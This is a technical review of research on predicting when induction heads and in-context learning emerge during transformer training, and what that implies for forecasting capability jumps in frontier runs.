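Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known progress measures in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. It soon memorised these pairs but answered the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump in accuracy known as grokking. The trained network represented each number as angles at five "key" frequencies and added the angles.

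Nanda and colleagues used this to build two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output, and *excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. Both began to show the new mechanism after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before the test loss dropped.

Nobody could have computed either measure at that point, because the five frequencies came from the finished network. With 56 candidates, there are about 3.8 million possible sets of five. Another of Nanda and colleagues' measures, the concentration of the weights on a few frequencies, doesn't require knowing which frequencies those are, but it rose sharply only in the same phase as the drop in test loss. They acknowledge that they can't predict when the transition will happen.

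In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak notes that an athlete's jump height may improve steadily while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises suddenly, so height is the better thing to track. But he says that for many real tasks we may not know what corresponds to height, "especially not before we solve the task". *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise argues that a smooth measure makes learning predictable only if researchers can identify the right one beforehand, and that a measure may be predictable and still fail to track the capability.

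The objection is weaker for induction heads than for most capabilities. Researchers now know how induction heads work, so they can choose a measure before the next training run starts. It is still hard to know which part of the mechanism to measure.

### Clamping parts of the induction circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, 2024) investigated which parts of the model delay the phase change. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences of two image-label pairs followed by a query image. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to find the correct label in the context. Accuracy first settled at 50%, because the model was choosing between the two labels in the context, and then jumped to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

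They then clamped parts of the circuit throughout training, replacing those parts' activations with what a perfect induction circuit would produce, and let the rest of the model learn.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention pattern | Everything else | Much the same |
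| Whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First-layer step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First-layer step and copying | Matching the query to the right key | Nearly smooth |
| First-layer step and matching | Copying the label to the output | Smooth |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact to produce the phase change: a first-layer step that finds the previous token and copies it forward, the match between query and key, and the copying of the label to the output. These correspond to $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in the minimal model of Muşat and colleagues. That model also implies the smooth curve for copying. With perfect attention, the output weight closes a constant fraction of its remaining gap per unit of time, which gives an exponential curve with no plateau.

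Adding image classes delayed the matching step but not copying, while adding labels delayed copying but not matching. Either addition delayed the phase change in the full model. The effect of labels supports Zucchet and colleagues' suggestion that a larger vocabulary lengthens the plateau by making the output mapping harder to learn.

Singh and colleagues tried to measure these smooth components during an ordinary run. They took checkpoints from normal training, gave each one a perfect previous-token pattern or a perfect match, and measured the loss. Both curves still showed a phase change. The smooth curves appear only in separate runs where the other parts are perfect from the first update.

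Clamped runs could also help with forecasting. They finish sooner than full runs, so researchers could use them to check whether a planned change in the data will delay matching or copying. This would forecast whether the onset comes earlier or later, but not when it occurs, and it requires a complete description of the circuit.

In a related experiment, Singh and colleagues trained the model with only one of its eight second-layer heads active, testing each head in turn. Every head learned the task alone, though more slowly than the full model. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to emerge in the full model, but how fast the other heads learned alone didn't predict the order in which they emerged.

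### Changes during the plateau

A measure that doesn't depend on knowing the circuit would be more useful for forecasting. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, looked for signs common to several small tasks. In their main task, a one-layer transformer with linear attention reads 16 numbers and outputs the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The first output is a copy of the first number, and the model learned this easy part during the plateau.

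Within the first 50 or so steps, the model also began to output the same token repeatedly, with about 80% of neighbouring outputs identical, and its internal vectors at different positions became almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. The repetition and the alignment then both weakened while the loss was still almost flat.

Attention also improved before the loss did. Gopalani and Hu measured this by summing the sizes of the attention values on the pairs of positions that the best solution uses, as a fraction of the total over all pairs. This fraction rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. Interventions confirmed that attention was the bottleneck. Multiplying the useful attention values by 10 from the start shortened the plateau, and multiplying them by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. Training that started with the final attention weights and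 embeddings had no significant plateau, but starting with the final MLP didn't help.

Like restricted loss, the attention measure can be computed only if the best solution is known. Repetition and parallel vectors can be measured without knowing it, and both also occur in real language models. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the vectors' cosine similarity rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. But Gopalani and Hu didn't compare these changes with the formation of induction heads. A language model learns a great deal before induction, and any of it could make the vectors less alike.

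The average loss can also hide transitions altogether. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the change in loss by individual token and by direction in weight space. To a first approximation, a direction $b$ contributes

$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

to the change in the loss on token $x$ between two checkpoints. They add a correction for curvature and then group tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

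In a three-layer model learning to add three-digit numbers, this method found a group in which 97% of the tokens required carrying a digit. When tokens were grouped by their ordinary loss curves, that share never exceeded 51% in any group. About a third of the method's groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups for particular grammatical constructions, also with sudden changes that the average loss didn't show.

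These results weaken the idea that a flat average loss means nothing is happening, but the method works only in retrospect. The directions come from checkpoints across the whole run, and Kangaslahti and colleagues discard any that didn't lower the loss by the end. They date a breakthrough by comparing the loss before and after it. If hidden breakthroughs are this common, a warning that some transition is coming would be right most of the time but uninformative, so a useful forecast has to specify which capability will emerge.

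### The participation ratio

Xu proposes a signal that can be computed at any checkpoint of a large model. Take 2,000 random sequences in which A B occurs and A later returns, and record one head's output vector at the second A in each. Stack these vectors into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$. The participation ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

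The participation ratio (PR) estimates how many directions an attention head's outputs occupy. It is 1 if all the outputs lie along one line and 20 if they spread evenly over 20 directions. A head that copies many different tokens has to produce many different outputs, so its PR could plausibly rise as it starts to specialise.

For the head that ends up as the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, the values were:

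| Tokens seen | PR | Attention to the correct token, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |

Xu describes this as a twelvefold lead in tokens, from 0.54 billion to the checkpoint where the head had passed 50 times the baseline. Much of that lead comes from the gap between the last two checkpoints. In a separate measurement at 2.1 billion tokens, the best head in the model had already reached 125 times the baseline. If that was the same head, the lead was at most fourfold. PR also fell by half between 0.54 and 1.07 billion tokens, so the timing of an alarm would depend on a threshold that Xu didn't fix beforehand.

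Xu checked all ten heads in the final induction circuits of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. For every head, PR was raised at or before the first checkpoint at which the head crossed its threshold, with a reported lead of one or two checkpoints. However, at least one head in each of OLMo 1B and OLMoE had already crossed by the first public checkpoint, so any lead for those heads can't be measured. Previous-token heads had no lead.

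Heads that never became induction heads also had raised PR. In attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token, PR rose two to four checkpoints before they formed. Some heads in the first two layers also had higher PR than the induction heads over the whole run. By the end of training, about 74 of Pythia 1B's 128 heads were sinks and three belonged to the induction circuit. If most future sinks have raised PR, a head with raised PR is far more likely to become a sink than an induction head. Heads that formed the induction pattern and later lost it also had raised PR, but they aren't false alarms.

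Xu recognises that PR indicates specialisation in general, so pairs it with a separate test of what each head attends to. That test identifies induction heads only once they have started to form, so using the two together loses most of the advance warning. Because Xu selected the ten heads from the final circuits, there is also no false-alarm rate. Howe's study of grokking is a reason for caution. Another spectral measure seemed to give a lead of 34,200 steps there, but in a follow-up test with the rule fixed in advance, it also set off alarms in runs that never generalised.

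### A forecast tested on new runs

Howe's main experiment meets the criteria for a forecast most fully. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their seeds, on an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and passages repeat at varying distances. The event to be forecast was an advantage of at least 2 nats on repeated random sequences in two consecutive evaluations. The alarm was a previous-token score of at least 0.10 in the first layer.

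The event came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier. Seeds with early alarms also had early events, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, ranked the seeds equally well but gave a median lead of only 50 steps, when the drop had already begun. A high correlation therefore does not show whether a signal comes early enough to be useful.

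Howe then publicly recorded the rule before training new models. It predicted that the event would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was correct for all ten runs of a wider model trained on less repetitive data, and for nine of ten runs on a different artificial language.

The fixed delay failed when Howe changed the optimisation settings. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm instead came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the event, with a median of 0.843. That gives

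$$t_{\text{event}} \approx 1.19\, t_{\text{alarm}}$$

with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. All five runs at a new learning rate fell inside it.

A constant fraction is expected if changing the learning rate only stretches or compresses training time, because every stage then scales by the same factor. The size of the fraction is harder to explain. In the minimal model with 100 pairs, the previous-token head reaches 10% attention with about 1% of the plateau left, whereas in Howe's runs about 16% was left. The theory predicts the right precursor, but far too late in the plateau. An adaptive optimizer may account for part of the difference, since it makes progress on a plateau more even.

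### False alarms and the trap language

To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that couldn't learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. In the first artificial language, none of these runs set off the alarm. Without repetition, the previous-token score never rose above 0.061.

Howe then built a second language to break the rule, in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition. All ten blocked runs gave false alarms, some as early as step 650. Natural text resembles this language more than the first, since the previous token also helps to predict the next one in natural text. The result also supports the idea that, in natural text, previous-token heads form in a separate, earlier stage because they are useful by themselves.

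The revised rule raised an alarm only when the previous-token score and a partial improvement in copying passed their thresholds at the same evaluation. It gave no false alarms in either language. In the second language, it ranked all ten seeds correctly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. But the rule is no longer a purely internal measurement, because it requires behaviour to have started to change. It uses a small improvement and evidence about the mechanism to forecast a large improvement.

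Howe calls the false-alarm rate certified, reporting no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Some of those runs were also easy cases because they used one-layer models, which cannot form the circuit.

In public checkpoints, previous-token heads also appear before induction, but these checkpoints can't be used to test the forecast. In Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the previous-token score was already 0.37 at 1.07 billion tokens, when the induction score was 0.019. At the next checkpoint, 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score was 0.93. The jump came between the same two checkpoints in all five models that Howe examined, so there were no differences in timing to predict. OLMo and OLMo-2 also had a previous-token head at a checkpoint where copying was still weak or absent.

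### Does looking inside beat batch and context size?

The batch-and-context law of Aoyama and colleagues predicts the onset step before training starts. It predicts the same step for every seed, so it doesn't distinguish Howe's fast runs from the slow ones. But the seeds didn't differ much. A constant forecast of 6,500 steps, based on the typical time for those settings, would have been wrong by at most 14%. Howe's fixed-delay rule cuts the error to roughly 2%, but it can't give a forecast until most of the plateau is over.

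The rule based on a constant fraction hardly improves on that simple guess. For an alarm at step 5,500, its interval runs from about 6,100 to 7,500, nearly as wide as the whole range across seeds. The rule is more useful under new settings, where nobody knows the typical time. In the small language model of Hoogland and colleagues, induction heads started to form six times later than the law predicts. The stage in which they formed began after about 1.3 times as many updates as the previous-token stage. Those stage boundaries differ from Howe's alarm and event, but the ratio suggests that an internal signal could have corrected the law's large error.

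Internal measurements also have an advantage when induction never emerges. The law would predict an onset time even for a one-layer model or for text without repetition, because its formula doesn't include the number of layers or whether the text repeats.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) ignores the mechanism and forecasts when a model will start to succeed at a task by training earlier checkpoints further on that task. This method could forecast emergence up to 4.3 times ahead in pretraining compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), but only about twice ahead on two other benchmarks. Howe's alarm comes 1.19 times ahead. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but knowing the mechanism doesn't by itself give a long warning.

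For induction, the two kinds of forecast work best in sequence. The law can indicate roughly when to start measuring often, and the previous-token score can then narrow the estimate. Pythia's saved checkpoints are too sparse for this. If its induction heads formed at about update 800, a warning lasting a sixth of the wait would span about 130 updates, but the nearest checkpoints are at updates 512 and 1,000. Anyone who wants the warning has to measure during training.

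## Does the formation of induction heads explain in-context learning as a whole?

The formation of induction heads explains only part of in-context learning. It explains most of the sudden improvement in the in-context learning score, because that improvement comes mainly from copying earlier text. It explains much less of few-shot learning, which in larger models depends mostly on other attention heads that develop later. In small models, in-context learning can also develop in several steps, or fade as training continues. A theory that correctly predicted when induction heads form would therefore predict when copying begins, but could still be wrong about the rest of in-context learning.

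### The claim and its evidence

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads may account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. Literal copying can't translate a sentence, so their hypothesis includes looser matching. In looser matching, a head finds an earlier token similar to the current one and predicts something similar to what followed it. In their 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that do this and also copy random tokens. One matches words across English, French and German. Another recognises lines built from the same template and puts about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions. These are a few selected heads, so they show that looser matching occurs but not how much in-context learning it accounts for.

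The strongest evidence comes from ablation, switching off a head in a trained model and measuring what gets worse. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning, as measured by the score, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The effects of separate heads in these models are nearly additive if the attention patterns stay fixed, so ablation gives a fair estimate of each head's share. Ablation is harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues point out that an MLP may use two heads but work reasonably well with one, in which case removing either would seem to do little harm.

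Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the full-scale models, where their main evidence is that induction heads form at the same time as the in-context learning score improves. Larger models have more heads, so other combinations of heads could form during the same period and contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. They also consider their evidence stronger for the phase change than for the end of training, because the mechanism could change while the score stays constant.

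### Lower loss and correct answers

The in-context learning score doesn't test few-shot learning, which often requires an answer that isn't in the prompt. For example, a model given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:" should answer "Cairo".

In the models of Olsson and colleagues, the in-context learning score stayed flat after the phase change. But in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that few-shot accuracy in Pythia kept rising throughout training. A theory that explains only the sudden improvement in the score does not explain this long rise.

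### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task, such as "give the capital". They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families.

To find function-vector heads, they first averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers among a prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with its average. They scored each head by how much this raised the model's output for the correct answer.

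Induction heads and function-vector heads were defined as the top 2% of heads on their respective scores, which is about 20 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 6.9B. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. But function-vector heads also had high induction scores, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile, so removing many of the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some function-vector heads.

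To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed the 1 to 20% of heads that ranked highest on one score, but kept any in the top 2% on the other. They removed each head by replacing its output with its average, then tested the models on 19 tasks that they hadn't used to find the function-vector heads.

| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on the in-context learning score |
|---|---|---|
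| Induction heads, sparing function-vector heads | About the same as removing random heads, in models above 1 billion parameters | The larger of the two, in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing induction heads | Large drop | Smaller, though the gap narrows with model size |

In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy. Most of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from the choice of measure and model size.

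Induction heads may still matter for few-shot learning. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. Few-shot performance fell more than when they removed random heads. This comparison can't rule out that some of the removed induction heads also carried function vectors.

The two kinds of head also develop at different times. In Pythia, induction heads appeared at around update 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, and function-vector heads at around update 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. These timings are rough because Yin and Steinhardt used only eight checkpoints per model. Induction scores rose sharply and levelled off, while function-vector scores rose gradually until the end of training. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier, but no induction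 head had started as a function-vector head.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared. A theory of induction heads might therefore predict when few-shot learning starts, even if it later depends mostly on other heads. Testing whether the rise in accuracy depends on the formation of induction heads requires changing the training.

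### Training that discourages copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) made that change in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained billion-parameter models with Pythia's settings and saved a checkpoint every 100 updates. They trained one model with HAPAX, a method in which the loss skips every token that completes a pair already seen in the context, about 32% of all tokens. At the remaining positions, repeating what followed the current token last time is always wrong, so HAPAX penalises copying as well as removing the reward for it.

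The HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences ended 66% below the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Its prefix matching developed gradually over 1,800 updates. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen tokens hardly affected copying, so having fewer training targets doesn't explain the difference.

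The HAPAX model was still capable of few-shot learning. On 34 tasks that require producing an answer instead of copying it, it averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples. When the researchers excluded examples containing the correct answer, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, and both began to improve at similar points in training.

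The in-context learning score, by contrast, improved suddenly in the ordinary model and got worse under HAPAX. But the sudden improvement in the ordinary model disappeared when Şahin and colleagues calculated the score only from tokens that copying can't predict.

This is the best evidence that few-shot learning doesn't need the phase change, but HAPAX didn't eliminate copying altogether. Accuracy was also very low on some tasks, such as translation (4 to 6%). The main comparison used one seed, though two more seeds and a 2.8-billion-parameter model showed similar trends.

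Sabry and Belz mixed repeated snippets of 20 random tokens into the training text, most often at the start of training. This strengthened induction heads but didn't reliably improve few-shot learning. At a billion parameters, the best mixture averaged 24.3 on 14 standard benchmarks, compared with 24.2 for natural text alone. With scores this low, a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

Few-shot learning and induction heads may start at similar times because they share a prerequisite, such as previous-token heads. If so, a theory of induction heads could correctly predict when few-shot learning starts in ordinary training runs, but only by coincidence. The prediction could then fail when the amount of repetition in the data changes, because more repetition would make induction heads form earlier but would not necessarily make few-shot learning start earlier.

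### Learning to infer a task in several phases

In the solvable models of the recall task, the context always contains the answer. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) removes the answer from the context. It defines three tasks, each with its own labels for the same 64 items. Each context shows four items with their labels under one task, followed by a different item for the model to label. The model has to store all three sets of labels in its weights and use the context to select the right set.

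A two-layer attention model with one head per layer learned this in three abrupt phases:

| Phase | Accuracy | What the model uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | Only the queried item |
| 2 | About 75% | The queried item and the labels in the context, but not which items they belong to |
| 3 | 100% | The complete item-label pairs |

It may seem odd that labels without their items would help. Suppose there are two tasks, $K$ items, and no label that belongs to two items in the same task. The queried item has two possible labels, and the correct one can't appear in the context because no other item has it. If the wrong one appears there, the model can rule it out. This happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, so the accuracy is

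$$\frac12 + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

or 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. Models restricted to the attention patterns of the second phase came very close to these values.

A theory with one onset does not account for the first two phases or for how the data determine which phases occur. The model skipped the second phase with 128 items and tended to skip the first with 32. Part of the theory may still apply, because the first layer in the third phase joins each label to the item before it, as a previous-token head does. The same setup produced an ordinary induction head when there was a single task and the queried item was always in the context.

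With two heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly because the heads learned different circuits in parallel, although attention inside the heads still changed abruptly. Several sudden changes could therefore underlie the gradual rise in Pythia's few-shot accuracy. Minegishi and colleagues found similar attention patterns in GPT-2 XL, with pairing in early layers and attention to labels in later ones, but they examined only the finished model.

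### In-context learning can fade

The timing formulas also assume that once in-context learning emerges, it stays. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that it can disappear while the training loss is still falling. Singh, Chan and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of labelled images in which the queried class always appeared earlier. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from the context or memorise it. To test for in-context learning, they gave the images new labels. Accuracy on this test rose, then fell as the model came to rely on labels memorised in its weights.

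An earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000 updates, before in-context learning peaked. Singh and colleagues (2023) ran most of their experiments for up to 50 million updates. In-context learning faded at every model depth they tried. It faded more slowly with more classes, and a moderately Zipfian distribution of classes delayed its peak. Penalising large weights seemed to prevent the fading, at least for as long as they trained the models.

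They didn't test large language models. Fading should be slower or less likely in those models because natural text has many rare words and a Zipfian distribution, and training usually includes weight decay. Few-shot accuracy in Pythia also kept rising over 300 billion tokens of training, which is evidence against fading on that scale.

### Strategies that help and then compete

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the fading of in-context learning in a two-layer attention-only model and examined what replaced it. The final strategy combined memory with context. The model copied the label it had memorised for the queried image from the context, whichever image that label was next to. If the label wasn't in the context, the model did little better than chance. Minegishi and colleagues saw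 a similar combination, but as an intermediate phase.

The second layer hardly changed during the switch. Putting its final weights into earlier checkpoints barely affected the models' behavior at any point after the initial plateau. The change happened in the first layer, where heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

The shared second layer explains why in-context learning appeared. A new model trained on data that only in-context learning could solve stayed on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when given the second-layer and output weights from the finished hybrid model. Weights from a separate run that could learn only the hybrid strategy also helped, but only if they were taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences. With weights taken once the hybrid strategy had fully formed in that run, in-context learning no longer emerged.

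Singh and colleagues (2025) summarise this in a toy loss with four trainable vectors:

$$\mathcal L = (E_{\text{context}} + \mu)\,E_{\text{hybrid}} + \alpha\lVert a \otimes d\rVert^2$$

Here $E_{\text{context}}$ is the error of the product $a \otimes b \otimes c$, and $E_{\text{hybrid}}$ is the error of $d \otimes b \otimes c$. The shared vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the second layer, so learning them helps both strategies. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$, which stand for the two uses of the first layer. Because $\mu$ is positive, only the hybrid strategy can bring the loss to zero. But $d$ has more entries than $a$ and takes longer to learn, so in simulations in-context learning appears first and then fades.

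The toy model reproduces the sequence of events but can't predict their timing, because its constants don't come from a transformer. It did suggest a successful intervention, which was to make the matching image in the context identical to the queried one. This removed the hybrid strategy's advantage, and in-context learning persisted.

The theorems about induction heads leave out this interaction. In them, memorised associations can only delay an induction head, not help it form or later replace it. A theory of the whole course of in-context learning would have to describe how both strategies develop after the onset.

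### What the 2026 checkpoints add

Few checkpoint studies from 2026 measure few-shot learning directly. Xu, for example, tests only copying. Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, use a better test of few-shot learning, although they mainly compare kinds of data and model sizes. Their 100 tasks transform strings of eight bits, and they compare accuracy on correctly paired examples with accuracy after shuffling the outputs among the inputs. Correct pairings helped models of language, genomes, proteins, images, time series and integer sequences. The pairings had only a weak effect in music models and none in chess models, so training on structured sequences isn't always enough to produce few-shot learning. Running this test on closely spaced checkpoints would show whether few-shot learning begins at its own point in training.

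Retrieving information from a long context may begin far later than induction. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) follows retrieval heads, which copy relevant information from elsewhere in a long context, through 45 checkpoints of one OLMo-2 run. Their number stayed near 100 until about 2 trillion tokens, hundreds of times later than induction heads usually form, then rose about 3.5-fold. With only one run, we can't tell whether the rise came from a change in the data or the learning rate, or was a delayed onset of the kind the solvable models describe.

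## Can these results help anticipate capability jumps in frontier training runs?

So far, these results help only a little with the jumps that matter most for safety. They show that a sudden change can follow regular laws, and developers can use them to decide what to measure once the mechanism behind an ability is known. For a new ability, such as exploiting software flaws, nobody knows the mechanism beforehand. The most worrying jumps also tend to appear between one model and the next, which theories of training dynamics mostly don't address. The forecasting methods with the best record don't use mechanisms. Recent theories of reinforcement learning are closer to what developers need, but they predict how existing behaviours will spread, not which new abilities will appear.

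### Do induction heads resemble the abilities that matter?

Lavie and colleagues write that if models acquire capabilities without any prior signal, they may move from one risk class to another before anyone can prepare. Researchers hope to learn from induction heads why an ability appears suddenly and what changes inside the model beforehand, and then watch for similar changes before other abilities appear.

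Zucchet and colleagues give a reason to expect some of these results to carry over to frontier training runs. They suggest that sharp transitions are likely whenever attention has to learn to pick out a few tokens among many. Both induction and recalling facts stored in the weights require this. If they are right, one theory could cover many abilities, and the training data would partly determine when each one emerges.

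Induction heads are an unusually easy case because they form so early. In Pythia they form between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens into a 300-billion-token run, within the first 1% of training. Researchers could repeat that part more than a hundred times with the compute for one full run, which they can't do for an ability that appears 90% of the way through.

An ability that emerges late leaves more time to react, if there is a warning sign. In Howe's experiments, the warning came about 84% of the way to the ability's emergence. If the same fraction held for an ability that emerges on day 90 of a 100-day run, the warning would come on about day 76, two weeks ahead. For induction heads in the same run, it would come less than three hours ahead. But nobody has shown that the fraction holds outside small transformers trained on artificial languages.

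Howe could choose a good alarm only because earlier researchers had worked out the induction circuit. Hacking might combine reading code, noticing a flaw, writing an exploit and recovering from failed attempts. Nobody knows which internal change would come first, or whether there is a single circuit to find. These skills could also improve steadily while success at the whole task rises suddenly, as with exact-match scoring. In that case, testing the steps one by one would give more warning than looking for a phase change.

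Experiments on small models are also informative about induction heads because model size hardly affects when the heads form. Such experiments are less informative about a capability like exploiting software flaws, because a two-layer model will never do this and the smallest model that can may be close to the frontier.

### Jumps within a run and jumps between models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines emergence by comparing smaller models with larger ones, whereas the phase change appears between checkpoints of the same model.

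A jump between two models can have several causes. The smaller model may have stopped training too soon. If the plateau lasts 100,000 updates at both sizes, a model trained for 90,000 updates lacks the ability and one trained for 120,000 has it. A theory of timing would help anticipate this kind of jump. It wouldn't help if the smaller model had too few layers for the task, or if the developer had changed the data, the reinforcement learning or the tools between the two models. Frontier developers often change all of these at once.

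*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* provides the best evidence that the two kinds of jump are related. It plots scores on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss for more than 30 models, which have 300 million to 32 billion parameters and were all trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The points from different model sizes and different moments in training fell on the same curves. On four of the benchmarks, which cover exam questions and school mathematics, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

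On this account, capability jumps between a smaller and a larger model because the larger model went through a jump during training that the smaller one never reached. But the experiments provide little evidence about induction heads, because the three models that the researchers followed most closely had checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart. Induction heads would normally have formed long before the first checkpoint.

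### Loss thresholds

At least four methods can forecast a capability without knowledge of its mechanism. They differ most in what has to exist before anyone can make the forecast.

| Method | What it requires | Reach so far |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | Models that have already crossed it | As far as the loss itself is predictable |
| Fine-tuning weaker models | Training data for the ability | About 2 to 4 times the compute |
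| Many random seeds | Dozens of runs at each scale | A probability, at scales already trained |
| Trend in benchmark scores | Models that already beat chance | Up to 1,000 times the compute |

A loss threshold is useful because developers can predict pretraining loss well. With a fixed amount of data, the loss of a model with $N$ parameters is roughly

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{a}$$

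where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and $N_0$ and $a$ are fitted constants. Setting $L(N)$ equal to the threshold gives the model size at which the ability should appear. The answer is fairly sensitive to errors. If $a = 0.3$ and the threshold is 0.5 nats above $L_\infty$, placing it 0.05 nats too high makes the predicted size about 30% too small.

The larger problem is that researchers find the threshold by looking at models that have crossed it, so they have none for an ability that no model yet shows. The paper concludes that extrapolating from models with higher losses can't predict every ability. The threshold of 2.2 also doesn't transfer to other models, because the loss depends on the tokenizer and the text. Instruction tuning after pretraining can also raise scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, so a threshold in pretraining loss doesn't determine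 what the released model can do.

### Fine-tuning a weaker model

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* avoids the need for a model that already has the ability. Fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models beat chance at it, and more fine-tuning data lets still weaker ones do so. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data $D$. They then fitted the pretraining loss $E$ at which accuracy starts to rise:

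$$E(D) = k\,(\ln D)^{a} + C$$

Here $k$, $a$ and $C$ are fitted constants, and $a$ is unrelated to the exponent in the scaling law. Reducing $D$ to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning. On four benchmarks, the forecasts fell within 0.1 nats of the loss at which models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved.

These tests used models that already existed, and some details favored the method. On GSM8K, three of the checkpoints used for the fit had technically passed the emergence point, although they scored below 3%. The researchers also repeated the GSM8K forecast with progressively fewer of the later checkpoints, and one forecast failed between two that succeeded.

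The method's one forecast beyond existing models is that emergence on APPS, a difficult coding benchmark, would have occurred at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta had scaled up LLaMA 2 on the same data. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved 0.16% of the problems. Checking the forecast would require training a larger model on that data.

The APPS forecast also shows that a tolerance of 0.1 nats can allow a large error in predicted model size. The predicted threshold was only 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model, but reaching it would take a model more than four times as large. At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats changes the required size by a factor of nearly three.

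Using fine-tuning to forecast dangerous abilities requires suitable training data, and fine-tuning may help less with agentic tasks that combine many skills. It is also unclear why fine-tuning works. It may speed up a change that pretraining would have produced later, in which case the result is a forecast. But it may instead bring out something the model has already learned. The ability would then be partly there already, and a developer should treat the result as a finding about the current model.

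### One run or many?

A forecast for a single large run can also fail because of luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40 digits.

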